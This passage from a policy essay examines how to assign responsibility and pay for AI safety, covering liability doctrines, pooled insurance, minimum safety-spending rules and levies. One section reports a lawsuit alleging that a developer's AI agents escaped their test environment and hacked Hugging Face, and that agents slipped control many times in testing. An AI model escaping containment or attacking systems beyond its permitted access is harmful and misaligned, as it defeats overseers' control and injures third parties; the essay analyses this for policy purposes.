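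In Wilson's terms, Sacks was arguing that AI safety rules are client politics, in which a few leading developers benefit and their smaller rivals and customers pay. This is plausible because compliance often has a fixed cost. A rule that costs every developer 10 million dollars a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns 10 billion, but 10 per cent from one that earns 100 million.

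Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also pointed out that SB 53 targeted the largest developers and spared smaller ones.

His reply is convincing for SB 53, which imposes some costs on the leading companies and little or none on their smallest rivals. It is less convincing for rules that would require approval before a release or limit the pace of progress. Such rules could protect the leading companies, and regulators might rely on those companies' experts to write the tests. Exempting small firms would not help a challenger about to become large.

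Mills reports that Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, suspects the opposite, that some AI leaders ask for regulation but want very little of it. OpenAI's record fits Penniman's view better than Sacks's theory. The company opposed SB 1047, whose size threshold would have exempted most startups, and later supported milder state laws.

Whether a rule is good does not depend on a company's motives for supporting it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for profit. A safety rule could likewise protect the public and enrich Anthropic. It is more useful to ask who would pay for each provision and who would write the standards. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI, so voters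 seem wary of leaving the standards to companies or politicians.

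## Assigning responsibility when no single actor causes the harm

A court can make a company pay for harm even when legislators have passed no rule against what it did, and the prospect of paying gives other companies a reason to take care. But courts normally have to connect the harm to a particular defendant, which is difficult when many companies and governments have contributed to it.

### The limits of "but for"

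People who sue usually have to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This test gives odd results when several people do the same thing. Suppose two careless campers each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed. Each camper can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. American courts generally make an exception in such cases and hold both liable.

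The exception does not help when each contribution is tiny. If ten thousand firms hand their decisions to AI and households lose influence over the economy, no household can point to a firm whose restraint would have made a difference, and every firm may have taken reasonable care.

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a test case for such harms in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers turns the dial on a different victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference made by any single turn, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the dial once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

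If an act were wrong only when it made someone noticeably worse off, none of these torturers would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In 2011 Shelly Kagan proposed a simpler explanation. He argued that if a thousand presses cause agony, at least one must make a difference the victim could report, so every press has some chance of causing real harm. Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no single press that makes a difference the victim could report.

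Kagan's reasoning fits the ten developers who each had a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, since each added a risk of its own. Parfit's principle is more useful for the ten thousand firms. It implies that they take part in the harm, but doesn't determine how much blame they deserve. The torturers could simply have stopped, whereas a firm that kept its staff in charge might have gone bankrupt.

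In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson objected to blaming only the person at the top, who may have known nothing, and to blaming the whole organisation, which excuses each member. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in programming, design, testing and the handling of complaints.

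### Four rules applied to one failure

Suppose a payments company runs its network on AI agents from two developers. Each developer had promised six months of safety testing but stopped after one because the other was about to release its model. Both models have the same flaw, and either one alone would have frozen the network. Payments stop for a week, which costs shops and their customers $1 billion. A chipmaker had supplied both developers, and its competitors would have done so if it had refused. The government could have ordered longer tests but did not.

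Under the but-for test, the two companies that broke their promises did not cause the harm, because fixing only one model would have changed nothing. The payments company and the government do meet the test, but the company bought products that most people thought safe, and American law largely protects the government from lawsuits over policy decisions. A court could treat the developers like the two campers, but it would still have to decide how much each party should pay, and there are at least four ways to do that.

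**Contribution** means charging each party for what it added to the harm. One method is to add the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and count how often each completes the combination that causes the harm. Here the harm requires the payments company and at least one flawed model. The payments company completes the combination in four of the six possible orders, and each developer does so in one. The developers' shares are small because either one's model could have caused the failure without the other's.

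Under the **benefit** principle, those who gained pay. Suppose the chipmaker made $500 million from this business, the larger developer $200 million, and the smaller developer and the payments company $100 million each, while the government collected $100 million in tax.

**Capacity** means assigning responsibility to whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. A government order to finish the tests would have cost the developers $40 million in total, while a manual backup system would have cost the payments company $300 million.

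Responsibility can be assigned by **role**, to those who failed in a duty that came with their position. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for the ship's safety.

| | Contribution | Benefit | Capacity to prevent the harm | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaker** | 0% | 50% | None, since rivals would have sold the chips | Broke no duty |
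| **Larger developer** | 17% | 20% | Only if the other developer also finished its tests | Broke its promise to test |
| **Smaller developer** | 17% | 10% | Only if the other developer also finished its tests | Broke its promise to test |
| **Payments company** | 67% | 10% | Yes, for $300 million | Met the usual standard of its industry |
| **Government** | 0% | 10% | Yes, at a cost to developers of $40 million | Had a power to act but no specific duty |

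The payments company therefore owes the most if responsibility is assigned by contribution, the chipmaker if by benefit, the government if by capacity and the developers if by role. Small changes in the facts also change the shares. If the chipmaker had no competitors, its share by contribution would rise from nothing to 42 per cent. The government's would rise by the same amount if failing to act counted as a contribution.

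The best rule for assigning responsibility depends on the purpose. Role is a good basis for blame, because it identifies those who knew what they were supposed to do. Capacity matters most for preventing the next failure, since punishing a party that could not have changed the outcome achieves little. Benefit is a reasonable basis for raising money, and a levy could collect each party's share.

### Liability without proof of who did it

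Courts have sometimes made defendants pay without proof that any one of them caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell who had fired it. The California court held each hunter liable for all of the damage unless he could prove that he had not caused it.

The Supreme Court of California extended this reasoning in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she attributed to DES, a drug that doctors had given her mother to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years she could not tell which had made her mother's pills. Only five were involved in the appeal, so the one responsible might well not have been among them, and the judges thought it unfair to hold those five liable for the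 whole injury.

The majority created market-share liability instead. If a plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills in question. On damages of $1 million, a company with a fifth of the market would owe $200,000. Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay although it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. The majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own product had caused.

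Dividing damages among drug companies by market share depends on every company having sold the same drug. AI models differ in how dangerous they are, and sales are a poor guide to the danger. Dividing damages this way would also bring back free riding. Suppose a developer with a tenth of the market could spend $20 million on tests that would reduce the industry's expected damages by $100 million. Its own share of the savings would be only $10 million, so it would not run the tests.

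Joint industry liability comes closer to addressing the structural problem. In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal court considered the cases of 13 children injured by blasting caps in 12 separate explosions. The six defendants made almost all the blasting caps in the United States. They had followed a common safety standard, which included putting no warning on individual caps, and had left some safety work to their trade association. The court reasoned that they had controlled the risk jointly. If the children could show that one of the six had made the caps, each company would have to prove that it was not responsible.

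The Supreme Court of California declined to apply this theory to DES because there were too many manufacturers, they had not handed safety work to a trade association, and the government had set many of their standards. But it discussed a law review article that extended the theory to treat the low standard itself as the cause of the injury, with every company that follows the standard helping to keep it in place. This view fits developers well when they shorten their tests because their rivals have done so.

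The frontier AI industry resembles the blasting cap industry more than the DES industry, since a few companies dominate it and some of them have founded an industry body. But joint liability could discourage the cooperation that makes safety cheaper. Companies that left safety work to a joint body would look more like they jointly controlled the risk, so their lawyers might advise against using one.

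### Pooled insurance

A government can also settle who will pay before anything goes wrong. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without cover. Each operator must buy as much private insurance as it can get, which in 2024 was $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The pool covers suppliers as well as operators, and after a serious accident operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove who was negligent.

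Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how carefully its competitors run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, though fear for the industry's reputation was probably the stronger motive. The Act also limits how much the industry owes for an accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, roughly twelve times the American pool.

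*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether insurance could make frontier AI safer as well as compensate victims. Insurance can make companies careless because the insurer pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer can also charge risky companies more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

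Insurance has the greatest potential where companies have weak reasons to be careful. A company has less reason to be careful when it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $1 billion, so it will take too little care. The article finds several other distortions in frontier AI, including the race for market share, founders' overconfidence and safety research that benefits competitors. According to the article, insurance is likely to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than customers, because customers already punish companies for defective products.

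Insurers often fail to realise this potential. Some set premiums too low to win business, or encourage customers to comply superficially and hide information. The article therefore recommends a legal insurance mandate that would cover only catastrophic risks and lead a few major developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. An insurer without competitors has no reason to underprice the risk. The law would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through insurers they wholly own, since they would then be insuring themselves. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but it did not fund the research.

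The proposal would suit the frozen payments network well, because shops could claim from the pool without showing which model had failed. Very large losses would still exceed the pool, which would cover at most $50 billion if five developers each owed up to $10 billion. A gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to insure, because it doesn't happen on a particular date and no payment would make up for it.

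### When there is a defendant to name

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models while testing them, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation.

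This is a much easier case than the payments network. The agents and the test environment belonged to one company, which also decided to use that environment, and without that decision the attack would not have happened. A public interest law group had already sued in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

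In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), however, an OpenAI spokesman says the suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That may be true, but it is a weak defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

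The state blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth before safety. If competition helped create that culture, a ruling against OpenAI would leave its rivals under the same pressure, although they would have a new reason to secure their tests. California's legal theory could also apply to them. The state relies partly on public nuisance law, as the headline of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) indicates. That law covers unreasonable interference with rights that everybody shares. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies over lead paint, without proof of which company's paint was in which house.

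### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to judge who is responsible for AI risks, before any court had done so. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 specialists completed all three. Each specialist rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

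The panel held general-purpose developers and governance bodies most responsible, giving them median scores of 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public who are affected by AI without necessarily using it mostly received 2 or 3. One specialist explained that these people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The panel also gave comparatively low scores to companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data.

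The survey defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, which correspond roughly to role, capacity and contribution. It left out benefit, the only one of the four rules that holds the chipmaker responsible in the payments example. Suppliers might have scored higher if the specialists had considered who profits. The single score also doesn't show why the specialists held an actor responsible. For example, a government that could prevent a harm and a developer that caused it might both receive a 5. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they note that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

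Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which no actor takes responsibility because many share it. Several layers of protection are useful if each actor maintains its own, but each may rely on the others instead. The protections maintained by developers and governments, the two groups with the highest scores, could even weaken together, because developers under competitive pressure may press governments for looser rules. They conclude that developers and governments should keep the main responsibility and that other actors should add to their efforts rather than replace them.

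### Whether a common duty dilutes particular ones

Calling AI safety a global public good may make this problem worse. Blomquist and colleagues point out that people often treat AI safety as the job of the leading companies and states, which gives those actors a clear moral reason to act. If safety is treated as all humanity's responsibility, a leading developer can blame everyone for its failure. Countries with no frontier developers might also have to follow rules designed for a danger they did little to create.

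The objection is a fair warning about rhetoric, but it relies on the assumption that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that each party has less of it when more parties share it. Parfit considered it a mistake to credit each member of a group with only a share of what they do together. Similarly, each of the two men in the hunters' case owed the full amount. Only the cost has to be divided, and the shares need not be equal.

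Climate negotiators faced the same dispute. Blomquist and colleagues trace the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the 1992 climate convention to developing countries' fear that emissions limits would hold back their industries. Under this principle, every country has a duty to protect the climate, but rich countries should take the lead. Applied to AI, it would place the strictest duties on the United States, China and the companies that build frontier models, while other countries might only have to report incidents and enforce basic standards. The American state laws already similarly reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

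Climate policy also shows how assigning different duties to different actors can fail. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for a fixed list of industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, partly because China had no limit, and within about a decade China had become the largest emitter. A fixed list of leading AI states or companies could go out of date much faster. Duties based on revenue or computing power would apply automatically to any newcomer that caught up.

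## Minimum safety spending and levies on AI companies

Liability makes companies pay after a disaster, if a court can decide who caused it. A government can instead make every developer pay for safety in advance. A minimum spending rule requires each company to use a set share of its money or computing power for safety, but leaves the company in charge of the work. A levy is a compulsory charge that goes into a common fund for a stated purpose, such as safety research.

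Both a spending minimum and a levy limit free riding, because no company can leave all the safety spending to its rivals. If the rule covers every company, it also reduces the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. The main difference is who chooses the research. Under a spending minimum, each company chooses, and it will prefer work that helps its own models. A fund financed by a levy can pay for things that no company wants to buy, such as shared emergency plans, but the researchers it supports may have no access to the newest models.

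### From a third of budgets to a quarter of computing power

The best-known proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers published in *Science* the following year. It called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets to safety and ethical use.

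Scientists from China and Western countries made a similar request that October, after the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. In their statement, published in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they called AI safety "a global public good". They asked leading developers to commit a third of their AI R&D to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. The two appeals were not independent, since Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao signed both. The statement gave no calculation to justify the one-third share and did not propose a legal minimum for companies.

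A third is far above the 6 per cent of research computing power that Anthropic estimated it used for safety in one week of July 2026, but the two figures are shares of different things. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so the 6 per cent figure does not capture its total safety effort. Suppose a company spends 80 per cent of its budget on computing power and 20 per cent on staff. If safety gets 6 per cent of the computing power and 30 per cent of the staff budget, it gets about 11 per cent of the total budget. A law would have to specify whether its minimum applied to computing power or to spending.

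In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed legal minimums for how AI companies use their computing power. It suggested that companies might have to use 70 per cent to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5 per cent for capability research, so safety would take five-sixths of all research computing power. The earlier proposals aim to expand safety work, while this one also aims to hold back capability research. A 100 per cent minimum for customers would amount to a pause.

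Companies could exploit the customer share. For example, a developer might sell access to its model to a firm that uses it to produce training data, and then buy that data. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data.

A conditional rule would cost less if the danger never appeared. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes first defining which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous. The government would encourage a company to move resources into safety, or into wider use of existing models, only once the company crossed a threshold. But safety research takes time, so a company that starts only at the threshold may start too late.

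### Who should give up computing power, and when

Gan models where the extra computing power for safety should come from. A laboratory starts by using 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. The transition to AI that surpasses human experts takes 18 months, as in the three-laboratory model of the race. Without more safety work, the transition carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI.

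Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of this learning happens anyway, for instance as the laboratory studies the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power that safety receives. If safety gets s per cent, the speed of learning compared with the start is:

½ + ½·√(s/5)

Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

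The regulator in the model is allowed to reduce the value customers get during the 18 months by at most 11.5 per cent, or roughly two months' worth. The table shows what this loss achieves if customers bear all of it.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra safety work** | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| **A fixed safety share** | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
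| **A high share early on, then the old one** | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| **Twelve steps** | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

Timing matters because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. Early cuts also hurt customers less, since the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

Taking computing power from capability research slows progress and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research finishes. If customers could use those chips at once, they would lose a lot by waiting, so the computing power for safety research should come from their share alone. Otherwise, capability research should give up some too. In Gan's main scenario, customers should supply all of it if they would end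 up with more than 63.5 per cent of all computing power.

When customers can't use the extra chips, the best fixed rule cuts capability research's share from 50 to 41 per cent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 58 to 55 per cent and delays progress by about five weeks. If the regulator were willing to sacrifice six times as much, capability research should give up some chips whether or not customers could use the extra ones. Even if customers could use every chip, the best plan would then lower the risk to 21 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if only customers gave up chips.

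The answer also changes when a laboratory already uses more than about 64 per cent of its computing power for research. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73 per cent of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That points towards slowing capability research, although the figure includes serving free users and some safety work.

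All these percentages depend on assumed risks. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and uses a judgement from the same example to set how well safety research works in the model. If the initial risk is 25 per cent, the twelve-step plan reduces it to 14 per cent. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends after the transition. If it continued, a fixed safety share would still leave a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. The model is therefore more useful for comparing spending rules than for predicting their effects.

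Gan's plans put most of the safety work, and most of any cuts to capability research, near the beginning, while the AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when risks are higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. Which timing is better depends on how much AI improves that research. In Gan's model, shifting safety work later relative to serving customers could make sense only if safety work became more than three times as productive over the transition.

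### Renaming old work

Gan assumes that a regulator can see what every chip is used for. In practice, much research improves both safety and capability, so companies could meet a safety minimum partly by relabeling research they already do as safety research.

Suppose a company spends 100 on research and reports 5 of it as safety work. A new law requires it to spend 33 on safety. The company relabels 18 of its existing spending as safety, such as training models to follow instructions and testing products before launch, and moves 10 from capability research into new safety work. Its reported safety spending has risen by 28, but only 10 of that is new safety work.

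The law still has some effect, because the company now does three times as much safety work as before. Some of the 18 it relabeled may also have been safety work all along. The greater harm is to competitors. A rival that honestly moves 28 into safety work has 67 left for other research, while the company that relabeled has 85, so the rule would give developers a new reason to cut corners.

A company could also shrink its reported research budget. If it spent 100 on research but classified 55 of that as "product engineering", its official research budget would be 45, and 15 spent on safety work would be exactly a third.

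The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they count as safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that labelled capability research as safety work would then have paid for research that its rivals could use. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it to improve capabilities, and would rise once the system worked. Companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the results less relevant to the systems that matter most.

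Publication is a good defence against companies that disguise valuable secrets, but it does little to prevent padding, because a company loses nothing by publishing 18 units of routine tests. Counting publications would not expose the padding either, because a count treats every item as equal. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a forum post that compares companies by their output, describes this as its biggest fault.

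Paying companies for extra safety work has a similar weakness. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) describes a proposed 25 per cent tax credit for AI security research, open to companies that publish their findings and spend more than in the previous year. The spending condition is easy to meet in an industry that grows this fast. If a company's research budget quadrupled in a year, it could cut the share for safety from 5 to 2 per cent and still spend 60 per cent more on it.

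In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) also complain of tiny safety budgets and "safety-washing". They propose combining research tax credits with penalties for companies that break safety rules. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. A credit against that tax would do little for them unless the government paid it in cash, so the penalties may have more effect for now.

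### Pigou's rule and the choice of tax base

Levies have an older theory behind them. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that a government could correct a harmful externality by taxing the activity that caused it. In its modern form, his rule sets the tax on each unit equal to the marginal external harm, which is the damage that one more unit does to other people:

Tax per unit = marginal external harm

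Suppose a unit of capability research costs a company $8 million. The first unit is worth $19 million to the company, and each further unit is worth $1 million less. The company buys 12 units, because the twelfth is worth just what it costs. If each unit also does $4 million of expected harm to outsiders, the last four units earn the company $6 million but do $16 million of expected harm. A tax of $4 million per unit makes the company stop at eight. Society is then $10 million better off, even if the government simply hands back the $32 million it collects.

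Nobody knows the marginal external harm of frontier AI. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the right tax would be $10 million. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would be $10 billion. Gan cites work by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

A levy can be worthwhile without meeting Pigou's standard. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to redistribute gains and losses, and to pay for oversight. These purposes can conflict, because a tax that stops a dangerous activity raises no money from it. A fund needs steady income, which is easier to get by taxing something companies will keep doing.

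Each possible tax base suits some purposes better than others.

| Tax base | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Few companies make the most advanced ones | Chips already in use escape, and harmless uses cost as much as dangerous ones |
| **Training compute** | Closely tied to building more capable models | Safety experiments also pay, unless auditors can identify them |
| **Tokens** | Companies already bill customers this way | Models that a company uses only internally escape |
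| **Revenue** | It appears in company accounts | It says little about danger, and a laboratory with no sales pays nothing |

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge, applied at the point of sale, on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. The tax would apply where people use a model, so a company could not escape it by moving its data centres, and countries without AI developers would collect some of the money.

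Companies could misreport token counts, because customers cannot see all the work a model does before it answers. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the counts from outside, then apply a standard rate if that fails, and inspect the system itself as a last resort. They think a token tax would harm innovation less than a tax on calculations.

But their aim is to reduce economic risks such as falling tax revenue and lost jobs. A token tax is less suitable for preventing a catastrophe, because it makes serving customers less profitable without making capability research more expensive. A company might respond by moving chips from serving customers to research, the opposite of what the AI Futures Project wants. A tax on training compute is better suited to preventing a catastrophe, while a small charge on revenue is a simpler way to raise money for a fund.

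Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that taxing computing power would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. This objection is strongest against a tax high enough to restrain development. A levy of 1 or 2 per cent would change companies' plans much less, but it would also do little to slow a race.

### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tried to estimate the right amount, starting from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. American agencies value a life saved at about $10 million on this basis, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than US output per person in 2024 (about $86,000).

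If ten years of spending could halve a 1 per cent risk, it would be worth up to $5,000 per person per year, or about 6 per cent of output. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of output every year on reducing AI risk is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if future generations count for nothing.

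One per cent of American output is roughly $300 billion a year. Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, is close to $40 billion a year by You's estimate. A levy on developers alone could hardly raise Jones's amount, so most of the money would have to come from general taxation. This is reasonable in principle, because most of the people safety work protects are outside the industry.

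Jones's method is better for estimating the value of safety than for estimating how much safety a given amount of money would buy. If there were too few skilled researchers or promising ideas, much of the $300 billion would achieve nothing. His case for increasing spending is much stronger than his case for any particular sum. As Gan notes, Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

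### The taxes proposed in 2026

Most American proposals would spend the money on something other than safety. The table draws on Faivre and Cen and on Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

| Proposed by | Tax or charge | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Representatives Jacobs, Casar and Foushee** | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more, with higher rates if unemployment exceeds 5% | Jobs in areas such as construction and care |
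| **Senator Wyden** | A new excise tax and changes to how data centres pay tax | Partly help for displaced workers |
| **Senator Warren** | A tax based partly on data centres' energy use | Investment in workers |
| **Senator Sanders** | A one-time 50% tax | A public stake in AI companies |
| **Senator Kelly** | Contributions from technology firms | Workers, infrastructure and the environment |

AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay Sanders's tax in shares, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei has also suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of models, with the government redistributing the proceeds.

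Money for displaced workers pays for a structural remedy, because it helps society adapt, but it does not improve safety tests or pay inspectors. More politicians have backed proposals to help these workers than proposals for a safety fund, probably because voters can picture losing a job much more easily than losing control of an AI system.

A levy has one political advantage over a spending rule. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome determined opposition.

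By early December 2026, no jurisdiction appeared to have enacted either a minimum spending rule or a levy to fund AI safety research. Illinois will charge large developers a fee when they file their disclosure statements, but this is closer to an administrative charge than a safety levy. Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which is a separate problem from AI safety. Gan points out that the White House accord six companies signed in September sets aside no computing power for safety research.

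### Who would spend the money, and what it would replace

Funding oversight would take only a small part of a levy. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models. A 3 per cent levy on one company's revenue of $10 billion would raise $300 million.

Spending larger sums well is harder. Officials may lack the expertise to choose between research projects, while those who have it often work for the companies or hope to receive the grants. An independent board could include both groups, as long as members did not vote on money for their own employers. Outside researchers would also need access to advanced models, which developers could refuse to provide even if the research were funded.

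The AI Futures Project's partial solution is to let companies donate computing power to safety non-profits instead of using it themselves. But a company that chose its own recipients could favour groups that never criticised it. A common fund could collect the computing power and distribute it by open competition.

How an agency is funded can also affect its judgement. If an agency received a fixed percentage of AI revenue, its budget would grow with the industry, and slower development would cost it money. A legislature could avoid this by setting the agency's budget first and then dividing the bill among developers.

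A fund might also replace safety work that companies would have paid for anyway, as the government's purchases did in the example of the five developers. Even without a fund, companies would keep doing the safety work that helps sell their products, so a fund should concentrate on safety work that doesn't help sales.

Minimum spending rules carry a similar danger, since a company that already spends 10 per cent on safety might cut that to 5 if the law required only 5. Nobody has measured either effect among AI companies, because neither instrument exists yet. A government could let companies subtract their own safety spending from the levy, which would reward those that did more. But it would then have to decide what counted as safety, which would bring back the labelling problem.

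### What earlier funds achieved

Governments have often reserved the revenue from a tax for a purpose related to what they tax. Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* mentions the American petrol tax, which pays for highways, and the British television fee, which supports the BBC. It suggests that a similar tax on AI could fund safety research, among other things. The petrol tax also shows that a levy can become inadequate over time. Congress has left the federal rate at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and since 2008 it has repeatedly had to top up the highway fund from other revenue.

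The US Nuclear Waste Fund had the opposite problem. Under a 1982 law, nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold, and the government promised to start removing their spent fuel by 1998, but it never opened a permanent storage site. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, the state fought the plan for decades, and the Obama administration abandoned it. In 2013 a federal appeals court told the government to stop charging for a service it had no plan to provide, and the fee fell to zero the next year. By then the fund held more than $30 billion. Taxpayers have since paid billions of dollars in damages to the power companies, whose waste mostly remains at their plants.

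Collecting money for the Nuclear Waste Fund was easier than spending it, which required Congress's approval each year and agreement on a disposal site. The law had secured neither. An AI safety fund would not need a disposal site, but it could stall in the same way if legislators agreed on a tax before they agreed on who could spend the revenue and on what.

Fees for drug approval have worked better. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers, and decisions became much faster. The law lets it collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug reviews above a set level, which prevents the fees from replacing public money. Critics worry that the agency has become too close to the companies that pay it. Drug companies get quicker decisions in return for the fees, which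 they badly want. AI developers would have a similar reason to pay for inspectors if they needed approval before releasing a model, but less reason to welcome a levy for research.

Australian farmers have accepted levies for research. Since 1989, many farming industries have paid into research corporations, and the government has matched their spending up to 0.5 per cent of the value of each industry's output. No single farmer would pay to develop a better variety of wheat that every neighbour could grow, so the levy solves a free-rider problem much like the one in AI safety. In 2011 Australia's Productivity Commission found that some of the public money had paid for research that farmers had good reason to fund themselves, and it recommended halving the limit on matching.

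The farmers' levies have lasted partly because the farmers who pay them also receive much of the benefit and have a say in how the corporations spend the money. AI developers with the same influence would probably choose research that made their products more reliable. A fund meant to prevent catastrophes would need people from outside the industry to set its priorities, since they would receive most of the protection.

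## Clubs that reserve benefits for cooperating states and firms

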